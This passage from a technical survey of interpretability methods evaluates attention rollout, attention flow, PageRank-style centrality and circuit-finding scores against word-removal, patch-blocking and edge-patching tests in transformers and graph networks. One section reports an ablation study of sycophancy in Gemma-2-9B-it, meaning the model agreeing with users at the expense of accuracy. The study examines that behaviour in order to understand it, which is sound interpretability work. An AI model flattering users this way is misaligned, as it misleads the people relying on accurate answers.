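Shapley values of the model's output are more informative than single removals when tokens can stand in for one another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that two interchangeable components, which both look irrelevant when removed one at a time, have the same positive Shapley value. Likewise, for the unit with a maximum output of 2, every single removal has an effect of zero, but the Shapley values of c, a and b are 0.72, 0.66 and 0.62, which happen to be in the same proportions as their rollout scores. An exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it has to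 run the model on every subset of the tokens, and a text of 20 tokens has about a million subsets. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which tokens could be added, and the error can be large.

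## Tests that remove words, image patches or edges

A path sum equals a causal effect only in networks much simpler than a transformer, so researchers test the scores on real models by removing parts of the input and comparing the change in output with the scores' ranking of those parts. In these tests, scores built from attention weights usually predict reliance better than chance. Combining weights across layers often improves little on a simple reading of the weights, and sometimes makes the prediction worse. Adding gradients improves the prediction more consistently.

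### Word removal in the verb model

Abnar and Zuidema tested their scores on their verb model by replacing tokens one at a time in 2,000 sentences. They calculated each score from the extra token's vector at each layer. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between these scores and the changes in the model's output when tokens were replaced.

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
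|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, both graph scores have much higher correlations than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer has a correlation of 0.69, so most of the gap comes from the choice of layer. The correlations also vary a lot across sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout at the last layer.

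Rollout and flow have low values at layer 1 because of their correction for the residual stream. At that layer, both scores are half the raw attention plus a half that the extra token gives to itself. Halving every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the extra token, which now always ranks first. The share that a token passes to itself purely through this correction halves with every layer and is down to 1/64 by the sixth. Some of rollout's improvement with depth may therefore come from the correction's shrinking effect.

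Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the scores only with gradients, on 100 examples. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 for the verb model. Low agreement with gradients doesn't prove low agreement with word removal, but it shows that the good results on verbs don't guarantee similar results elsewhere. The verb task is unusually favourable because the answer depends mainly on one noun.

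### The masking curve

Removing words one at a time misses words that can stand in for each other. Most later studies instead remove words cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly.

The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a given percentage $k$ of masked words,

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{\,k})\Big],$$

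where $\hat y$ is the model's original prediction for text $x_i$, $\tilde x_i^{\,k}$ is the text with its top $k$ percent of tokens masked, and $N$ is the number of texts. Azarkhalili and colleagues computed this for $k$ = 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and averaged the nine results.

Suppose that masking a few decisive words lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.45, and that masking anything else has no effect. A ranking that puts these words in the top 10 percent has an AOPC of 0.50, while one that doesn't reach them until the 50 percent level has an AOPC of 5 × 0.50 / 9, or 0.28. Each level of delay lowers the AOPC by 0.056.

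Azarkhalili and colleagues compared 16 methods on five BERT classifiers, each with about 109 million parameters. Four judge whether a review is positive, and the fifth sorts news articles into four topics. The table shows AOPC for the methods most relevant to centrality.

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp | Amazon | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.343 |
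| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| PageRank, attention only (PR-A) | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| Attention and gradient, no walk (AttGrads) | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 | 0.379 |
| Attention, gradient and word features, no walk (AttCAT) | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 | 0.404 |
| PageRank, attention times gradient (PR-AG) | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 | 0.415 |

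Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. PR-A does better than raw attention on all five. PR-AG has the highest AOPC of the 16 methods on four datasets. On the fifth, Yelp, a method that propagates relevance backwards from the output has the highest AOPC, 0.443.

The comparison has no random baseline, but the researchers also masked the lowest-ranked words first, which serves as a substitute. A ranking unrelated to reliance would give about the same AOPC in either order. On average, masking the top-ranked words lowered the probability by more than masking the bottom-ranked ones, by a margin of 0.14 for rollout, 0.20 for raw attention, 0.26 for PR-A and 0.34 for PR-AG. So even rollout, the weakest of the four, partly reflects what these classifiers rely on.

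Azarkhalili and colleagues also recorded the classifiers' F1 after masking the top-ranked words, where a lower value means a better ranking, and these results were more mixed. PR-A did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, and PR-AG came first only on long film reviews. On news, rollout had the lowest AOPC of all 16 methods, yet its F1 of 0.61 was slightly better than PR-AG's 0.62. The F1 results deserve some caution because the rows for raw attention and a gradient method match in 19 of 20 entries, although the two methods differ on AOPC everywhere, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

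Masked texts are also unlike the texts the classifiers normally process. Five of the nine levels mask at least half the words, and the masks themselves may change the output. The results suggest that this effect was small for long film reviews. When the researchers masked the words that PR-AG ranked lowest, at levels up to 90 percent, the probability fell by an average of only 0.012. The average fall was 0.122 for short reviews, where the masks themselves may have lowered the probability, or the words that PR-AG ranked low may have mattered more.

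Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested Generalized Attention Flow, their method based on maximum flow, using classification metrics, AOPC and a measure similar to AOPC that is based on log probabilities. They report that one variant of the method did better than earlier methods in most of their classification tests. The experiments on PR-XAI include neither this method nor the original attention flow, so they don't show whether a random walk or a maximum flow ranks words better.

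### What the walk adds and what the gradient adds

PR-A raises the average AOPC by 0.036 over raw attention, and PR-AG raises it by another 0.036, so the walk and the gradient seem at first to contribute equally. On the scale above, each gain is like reaching the decisive words 6 or 7 percent of the text sooner.

But the first step may not measure the effect of the walk, because PR-A's ranking of the input tokens comes almost entirely from layer 1. If the raw-attention baseline uses a later layer, PR-A could do better only because it uses layer 1. In the verb model, the choice of layer alone made the difference between 0.69 and 0.29. The comparison lacks an easily computed control, the total attention each token receives in layer 1.

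PR-A's advantage over raw attention is also smaller in other models. In DistilBERT, the two tied at 0.355 on short film reviews and were almost level on Yelp, at 0.379 and 0.375. In RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT but trained differently, PR-A led by 0.011 on the film reviews and 0.032 on Yelp.

It is also unclear how much the second step, the walk, contributes. AttCAT uses gradients without a walk and achieves about 85 percent of PR-AG's gain over raw attention. The remaining 0.011 corresponds to about 2 percent of the text. On DistilBERT, AttCAT did better than PR-AG on both datasets tested. But AttCAT also uses features of the words that PR-AG does not, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the walk's effect. AttGrads is more similar to PR-AG and trails it by 0.036 on average, so the walk may still make a real contribution.

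Azarkhalili and colleagues argue that the walk matters most in long texts because it can follow indirect connections. They tested this on 2,000 film reviews with ModernBERT, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. PR-AG led AttCAT by 0.011 on reviews of up to a quarter of the maximum length, and by 0.031 on reviews of all lengths. They also added 100 to 200 tokens of neutral text before and after each review. Of PR-AG's top 10 percent of tokens, 71 percent still came from the review, compared with 68 percent for AttCAT and 61 percent for raw attention. This second experiment measures how stable the scores are, without removing any words. Neither experiment includes PR-A or AttGrads, so the advantage on long texts could come from the gradients, the walk or both.

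Describing each layer more fully can also improve on attention weights. *TensorLens* (2026) represents the whole transformer as a higher-order attention tensor. In tests on BERT and the image model DeiT, its rankings did better than those from several ways of combining attention matrices, including versions weighted by value vectors and corrected for the residual stream and normalization. These tests measured how much the model's final internal vectors changed, and those vectors can change a lot even when the answer stays the same.

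### Image patches

Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank, their random-walk score for a single attention matrix, on image classifiers that split a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Using 5,000 pictures, they blocked attention to the highest-ranked patches, a few more at each step, by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity. They then plotted accuracy, as a fraction of its original value, against the number of blocked patches. The table gives the area under this curve, averaged over several models in each family. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster.

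| Order of blocking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Attention from the central patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank does best in every model family. But total attention received, which is a single step of the same walk, achieves 98 percent of TokenRank's advantage over random order in ViT, 91 percent in CLIP, 93 percent in DINOv1 and 72 percent in DINOv2. Further steps therefore improve the ranking only slightly, except in DINOv2. Even one central patch's attention to the others works about as well as the total.

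Random order is also too easy a baseline to beat here. Blocking a patch that receives a lot of attention forces a head to redistribute a lot of weight, whatever the patch contains. A random patch usually receives little attention, so blocking it hardly changes what the head does. A fairer control would block random sets of patches that receive the same total attention.

Erel and colleagues blocked attention only in the first half of the layers. They blocked the same number of tokens in every head, chosen by scores calculated for that head. This differs from removing a patch from the picture, because the patch's residual stream remained in place and later layers could still read it. The results therefore concern the model's reliance on groups of attention edges. In one DINOv2 model, blocking fewer layers hardly changed accuracy, and blocking more layers reduced it too steeply for a useful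 comparison.

They also left out several extra tokens in DINOv2, called registers, and the classification token, whose final vector many of these models use for their answer. The classification token ranked first in almost every head and layer, and blocking it caused an extreme drop in accuracy, so in that sense the top of the ranking was right. But the token has a special role in the model's design, so its importance is weak evidence about whether centrality can distinguish one ordinary patch from another.

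Erel and colleagues also tested their method of weighting heads by the second-largest eigenvalue. It made accuracy fall faster than equal weights did. But random weights also made accuracy fall faster than equal weights, which they attribute to the model being more sensitive when some heads lose nearly all their tokens. So only the advantage over random weights is evidence for using the eigenvalue.

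### Sizes and signs

A masking curve depends only on how the scores rank the words. Suppose removing each of four words lowers the probability of the answer by 0.40, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. Scores of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23 produce the same curve as scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, although in the first set all four words look about equally important. A good AOPC therefore doesn't justify reading the scores as shares of influence.

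A word can also lower a model's confidence in its answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) test whether the sign of a token's score matches its effect on that confidence. For each input, they remove the token with the largest absolute score and measure how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They count a violation if the score is positive and confidence rises, or if the score is negative and confidence falls. They average over three removal methods (deleting the token, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask) because each creates unusual inputs in its own way.

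They applied the test to nine methods and several kinds of model. The next table covers VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about pictures. Its last column gives the rank correlation between the size of a token's score and the size of its effect.

| Score | Violation rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.468 | 0.000 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.454 | 0.360 |
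| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.105 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer (AttGrad) | 0.287 | 0.131 |
| Relevance times gradient, all layers (TransAtt) | 0.265 | 0.299 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers (GenAtt) | 0.212 | 0.434 |

The token with the highest attention or rollout score counted against the answer in more than 4 of 10 cases, almost as often as a random token did. Raw attention did better in simpler models, which had one attention layer on top of a recurrent or convolutional network. There, its top token counted against the answer in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random scores.

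Part of this failure is inevitable because attention scores are never negative, but part comes from picking the wrong tokens. On one set of picture questions, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.40. Multiplying attention by the gradient's absolute value, which keeps every score positive, lowered the rate to 0.25. Multiplying by only the gradient's sign gave 0.27, and multiplying by the full gradient gave 0.06. The improvement from absolute value alone suggests that many of the violations involved tokens that barely mattered, whose effect is almost as likely to be in one direction as the other. The violation rate exaggerates how often attention highlights a token that strongly opposes the answer, because the test counts a change in confidence of 0.001 the same as one of 0.5.

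The last column of the table tests centrality more directly, and it contradicts the result from the verb model. Combining layers made the ranking worse when the edges carried only attention weights, with a correlation of 0.105 for rollout compared with 0.360 for raw attention in the last layer. When the edges carried attention times gradient, combining layers raised the correlation from 0.131 to 0.434. A plausible reason is that multiplying matrices compounds the errors in the edge weights, so a path calculation helps only if the weights are good enough.

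*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) introduced TransAtt, and some later papers, including *TensorLens*, modeled their masking experiments on the ones it reported. On the text classifiers of Azarkhalili and colleagues, TransAtt had a higher AOPC than rollout on all five datasets, though the difference was only 0.001 on long film reviews.

Masking the lowest-ranked parts of a picture first is a more sensitive test of whether it helps to let scores be negative. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares a score that can be negative with an earlier method that also combines attention and gradients. The two did about equally well when the highest-ranked parts were masked first, but the signed score did clearly better when masking started from the bottom. This is because it ranked the parts that favoured a competing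 answer, such as a zebra, lowest, and masking those first helps the model keep its original answer. The paper calls such experiments a crude indicator of how good an explanation is.

### Edges in graph networks

The strongest result for path sums comes from another kind of network, the graph attention network (GAT). Like other graph neural networks, a GAT takes a graph, such as scientific papers connected by citations, and updates each node's vector with information from its neighbours. Attention weights determine how much each neighbour contributes. The edges are part of the input data, and the same edge can carry information in every layer.

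Shin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, propose a score called GATT for these edges. It traces all the routes by which information from an edge can reach the node whose label the network predicts. For a network with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, with respect to target node $v$, is

$$\phi^v_{i,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{j,i},$$

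where $A(m)$ is the attention matrix of layer $m$. For $m = L$, the product in the first bracket is the identity matrix. The rest is rollout's calculation applied to edges: the weight on the edge, multiplied by the weights on every later step to the target.

In one of their examples, node 40 is a neighbour of the target, node 27. The edge between them has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The first-layer weight is multiplied by 0.25, the weight of the target's connection to itself in the second layer, because information arriving in the first layer must still pass through that connection. The score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. The usual method averages an edge's weights over the layers, which would give 0.575 regardless of which node's label is being explained.

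Shin and colleagues took 100 target nodes from each of seven datasets. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the attention score before the softmax to zero and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell. Across GATs with two and three layers, the Pearson correlation between GATT and this fall ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Averaging attention over layers gave correlations of 0.05 to 0.37, and random scores gave correlations near zero. This test is more demanding than a masking curve because Pearson correlation depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

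They also removed parts of the formula to measure how much each contributes. When they added up an edge's weights over all its routes without multiplying by the later weights, the correlation in two-layer GATs fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.77–0.81 on three citation datasets. In three-layer GATs it fell from 0.85–0.87 to 0.42–0.67. Multiplying weights along the paths therefore matters, especially in deeper networks. None of the text or image experiments isolates the contribution of paths as clearly.

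Path sums are exact in a linear network, and these GATs are much closer to one than a transformer is. They have two or three layers and one attention head, and the intervention acts on the same edges that the score ranks. The correlation was only 0.03 to 0.27 in GATv2, a variant with a small change to how it calculates attention scores.

The intervention itself may explain some of that drop. Setting a score to zero before the softmax weakens an edge only if the score was above zero. If two neighbours both have scores of −1, each gets a weight of 0.5, and setting one score to zero raises its weight to 0.73. The size and even the direction of the effect can therefore change with the range of a network's scores. Shin and colleagues leave the effect of attention design to future work. In GATv2, GATT remained useful for the coarser task of identifying edges whose weakening changes the predicted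 label. The chance that it ranked such an edge above one that did not change the label was between 0.64 and nearly 1.

### Models that write text

None of these removal experiments uses a model that generates text. The verb model and the BERT classifiers have no causal mask, so they avoid the positional bias it causes. They also produce a single label, while a text generator makes a new prediction for every token, each with its own attention graph. High correlations in small classifiers are therefore weak evidence that the same scores are reliable in a current language model.

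*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) offers some indirect evidence. It examines cases in which a transformer left out a negation, such as translating the Chinese for "not fortunate" as "fortunately". Tang and colleagues calculated the attention flow from the layers that write the translation back to the negation word in the source text. From English to Chinese, the average flow at the last layer was 0.77 for negations the model translated correctly and 0.78 for those it dropped. Across both directions and all the layers examined, the correlation between flow and correct translation was never stronger than 0.15.

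Tang and colleagues infer that the information reached the part of the model that writes the translation, but that this part failed to use it. Attention flow cannot establish that the information arrived, because it ignores what the attention heads copy. The figures do show that a word can have a high flow score when its meaning is missing from the translation. A dropped negation might still have influenced other words in the translation, and testing this would require removing the negation from the source sentence and translating it again.

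## Tests that intervene on heads and connections inside the model

Most experiments on heads and connections use models that generate text, which the word-removal tests did not include. These experiments also test graphs whose nodes are the model's components instead of token positions.

### Information flow routes against edge attribution patching

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding a circuit, the part of a model that performs a given task. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks. An edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input. Each method scores the edges, and the highest-scoring ones form the circuit.

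Information flow routes, a method that Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, needs only one undisturbed run. In the benchmark's version, the importance of component $u$ to a later component $v$ is

$$\text{imp}(u,v) = \frac{\max(\lVert a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert a_u - a_v \rVert_1,\, 0)}{\sum_{u'} \max(\lVert a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert a_{u'} - a_v \rVert_1,\, 0)},$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$, $a_v$ is the input of $v$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The closer a component's output is to the vector that $v$ reads, the higher its score.

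Suppose $v$ reads the vector (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1) from one component and (1, 1) from another. The first component gets 6 − 2 = 4 and the second 6 − 4 = 2, so their shares are 0.67 and 0.33. But if $v$ uses only the second coordinate, both components contribute equally. A component that writes (−1, −1) would score 0, even if it changed the answer a lot. The method therefore accounts for what components write, which attention weights don't, but not for how $v$ uses it.

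Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output between two prompts by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $v$'s input. A variant called EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts, so the estimate depends less on the gradient at a single point.

### How the benchmark scores a circuit

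To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues keep its edges intact and give every other edge the value it would have on the contrasting prompt. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness,

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every edge replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model. They repeat this for circuits with between 0.1 and 100 percent of the edges, and summarize the resulting curve in two ways:

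- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it can exceed 1 because leaving out harmful edges can make a circuit outperform the full model.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and a circuit that outperforms the model counts as an error.

CMD is the better measure of reliance because methods score well on it by finding every edge that matters, whether it helps or hurts. The largest partial circuit has half the edges. If a method's circuits recover none of the model's performance up to that size, drawing a straight line from that point to the full model gives a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25, which is almost exactly what random rankings score.

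The models range from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The table shows CMD.

| Task | Model | Random | Information flow routes | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
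| Indirect object | Qwen 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | Gemma 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
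| Science, easy | Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science, easy | Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On average, information flow routes score 0.61, compared with 0.72 for random rankings and 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs. They close about 16 percent of the gap between random and perfect rankings, while EAP-IG-inputs closes about 91 percent. They do worse than random in three of the 11 cases. On the indirect-object task in Llama, their score of 0.83 means some of their circuits did worse than the empty circuit.

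Information flow routes have their best result on arithmetic, where their CPR of 0.89 is well above the 0.55 of edge attribution patching but below the 0.99 of EAP-IG-inputs. Results can also vary between sets of questions, as on the hard science questions, where information flow routes had a CMD of 0.76 on the public test set and 0.53 on the private one.

The comparison favours edge attribution patching in one respect, because it uses the same contrasting prompts as the evaluation. But when Mueller and colleagues replaced the activations from the contrasting prompt with average activations, the method's mean CMD over the 11 cases rose only to 0.19, still far better than 0.61. The gradient also depends on which two answers the researcher compares, whereas information flow routes give the same graph for every pair of answers.

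### When measured effects also mislead

For most of these models, nobody knows the true circuit, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a small six-layer model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. They measured how often each method ranked an edge inside the circuit above one outside it. Information flow routes did so 71 percent of the time, the same as EAP-IG-inputs and close to edge attribution patching's 73 percent. An undisturbed run can therefore contain useful information about a circuit, at least in a small model trained to use a known one.

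Exact activation patching of one edge at a time scored only 28 percent, below the 44 percent for a random ranking. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was a poor 0.49 in Qwen but 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the best of any method. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of changing single edges may not predict the effect of changing many together.

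The second reason cannot explain the whole difference, since edge attribution patching also scores edges one at a time. Self-repair may contribute, because fully replacing an edge can trigger it, while the tiny change a gradient describes may not. Whatever the cause, agreement with single-edge effects may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a graph score to identify a good circuit.

Scores that rank heads instead of connections are also at a disadvantage on the benchmark. Including a head counts as including all its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of whole heads cannot be as small. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 when it scored the components' outputs and 0.03 when it scored edges. A head's centrality would have the same disadvantage.

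In a later shared task based on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried information flow routes but left them out of their entry because the results were clearly weaker. The entry, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a method that learns which edges to prune. Over three combinations of model and task, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs, and CMD was 0.03 for both.

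### A graph built from the model's weights

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, built a graph without running the model on any text. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the indirect-object study.) The map uses the matrices fixed in training to measure whether one component writes in the directions that another reads. For a component with write matrix $W$ and a later one with read matrix $R$, the coupling is

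$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If one component writes only along a single direction and the other reads only along a direction at 60 degrees to it, $C$ is 0.5. For random orientations, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream's vectors. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, so even a small coupling can be far above chance.

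Each pair of heads has three couplings, because the earlier head's output can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. The queries and keys affect where the later head attends. The map can therefore include connections like those from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, which an attention graph leaves out. But the map shows only which connections the weights permit, not which ones the model uses on a particular text.

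GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible couplings between its 144 heads. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their kind and the distance between layers, then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities with many internal links. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

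Wang tested this community on prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict only the second block, by copying the first. Wang measured copying as the difference in loss between the blocks, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Wang then replaced the outputs of the community's heads with their averages and compared the results with those from doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

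| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying destroyed | Median of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| One earlier head, L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The remaining 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the remaining 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

L4H11 attends to the previous token and has the strongest coupling to the keys of every induction head. Ablating it alone has little effect on copying. Ablating the other 24 heads reduces copying by an amount within the range for the random sets, one of which reduced it by 36.1 percent. Ablating all 25 reduces copying by 72.9 percent, even though the five induction heads are intact. The group selected using the graph is therefore much more important than the separate effects of its parts would suggest.

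Ablating the whole community mostly damaged copying. The loss on the first block barely changed, from 12.61 to 12.41, but the loss on the second rose from 0.21 to 11.76. On ordinary text, the loss rose by 0.51.

The result was equally clear in GPT-2 medium, where ablating a 47-head community destroyed 93.4 percent of copying, compared with 2.0 percent for random sets. It was less clear in some of the other four models. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of the same size destroyed 63.5 percent, so the community's 101.3 percent is weak evidence for the map. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, too many for a precise finding, although ablating random sets of equal size from outside it destroyed only 2.9 percent.

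In GPT-2 medium and large, the induction heads' attention patterns did not predict the effect of removing them. Wang identified these heads by how strongly they attend to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating the five heads that do this most destroyed only 4.7 percent of copying in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2 large. These heads may still do the copying in a normal run, since ablating the rest of the community in GPT-2 medium destroyed 75.4 percent of copying and ablating the whole community destroyed 93.4 percent.

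### Centrality on the communication map

Wang ablated only the community whose function was already known, so the experiment does not show that the other four communities have functions of their own. It also does not show that the most central heads matter most, because finding a community does not rank the heads within it.

A test on neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, comes closer to testing centrality. Wang ranked all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small by a kind of degree centrality, the sum of their squared couplings to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed 0.6 percent of copying, and ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5 percent. Ablating random sets of 1,000 removed a median of 0.1 percent and a maximum of 0.9 percent. The ranking is therefore informative about what the model relies on for copying, although that reliance is spread over hundreds of neurons.

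Wang also scored directions in the residual stream by their total coupling to all the heads and to the matrices that handle the model's input and output. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions with the highest totals destroyed 46 percent of copying. Wang also took the ten highest-scoring directions and deleted the two that carried the most information about position relative to information about the token, which destroyed 95.8 percent. Total coupling alone was a poor guide to which of these directions matter most for copying. The second deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1, so it damaged much more than copying.

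### A head that ablation revealed

Looking at attention patterns can also miss a head altogether. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They gave the model 948 situations with social pressure to agree, each with a neutral instruction and with three others that encouraged agreement out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They ablated the 96 heads in six of the model's layers and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

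The head most specific to sycophancy by their measure was L30H7, in layer 30. They call it "the head that ablation reveals" because their six measures of attention patterns had not picked it out, so a ranking based only on where heads attend would have missed it.

It is less certain how much the model relies on L30H7. Jain and colleagues measure a head's specificity by dividing the effect of setting its output to zero by the effect of replacing that output with its average. They interpret a high ratio as a sign that the head carries information the average cannot replace. But a high ratio means that the average does much less damage than zero, which could equally be because the head mainly supplies a constant that later components need. Swapping in the head's output from the neutral version of the same situation would distinguish between these possibilities.

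Individual heads also had small effects. Ablating all the highest-priority heads for the warm kind of agreement disrupted less than 5 percent of the whole layer's contribution. Some pairs of heads had a much larger effect together than either head alone, while heads in other pairs seemed to compensate for each other.

Jain and colleagues found a similar gap between what they could read from the model and what it relied on. Adding a few directions to the residual stream in neutral runs reproduced 98 percent of the shift towards approval-seeking agreement. Removing the same directions from runs already showing this behaviour changed it by less than 7 percent. The directions were nearly sufficient for the behaviour but far from necessary, so finding a clear representation of a behaviour doesn't show that the model depends on it.

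### Attention graphs without an intervention

In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) applied network science to attention weights. Graph transformers classify the nodes of a graph, such as web pages connected by links, and treat each node as a token. El and colleagues averaged the attention matrices across heads and multiplied them across layers, which is rollout without the correction for the residual stream. Their models had at most two layers and two heads.

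When any node could attend to any other, the graphs that El and colleagues built from the strongest attention weights barely resembled the original ones. Overlap with the real edges, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, was below 4 on all seven datasets. A few nodes received a great deal of attention from all the others. The researchers call them reference nodes and suggest that the model classifies each node by comparing it with them.

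This is a hypothesis about reliance, but the main experiments measure attention and accuracy without removing the reference nodes. One could test it by blocking attention to the reference nodes and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from blocking other nodes that receive as much total attention.

Shin and colleagues' path score multiplies attention matrices in a similar way, but its high correlations come from networks in which a node can attend only to its neighbours. Those correlations do not show that the most attended nodes matter when every node can attend to every other.

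El and colleagues also found that models with different attention patterns can have similar accuracy. In models that encouraged attention to nearby nodes, each node mostly attended to itself, while unrestricted models had reference nodes, yet on some datasets the two did about equally well. El and colleagues conclude that the models use different algorithms. This is plausible, but the differences in attention could also have little effect on the output, as in some of the classifiers in the 2019 debate.

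### Path sums with estimated effects as edges

Rollout can fail because adding up paths is the wrong calculation or because attention weights are the wrong inputs. A graph whose edges estimate causal effects helps separate these possibilities.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such graphs in 2025 as attribution graphs. The nodes are features, patterns of activity that a second network learns to detect in the model's internal vectors. Each edge is an estimate of how much one feature directly contributes to another on a particular prompt. A feature's influence on the output combines all the paths from the feature to the output, as in Katz centrality. Wang notes that the learned features only approximate the model's computation. The original graphs also hold the attention weights fixed. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers extended the graphs to explain attention scores in terms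 of pairs of features.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a closely related method, called RelP, that works on the model's own neurons and heads. It therefore needs no learned features. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and on a contrasting one.
2. Freeze the attention weights, the divisors used in normalization, and part of the nonlinear function in the feed-forward networks at their values on the first prompt.
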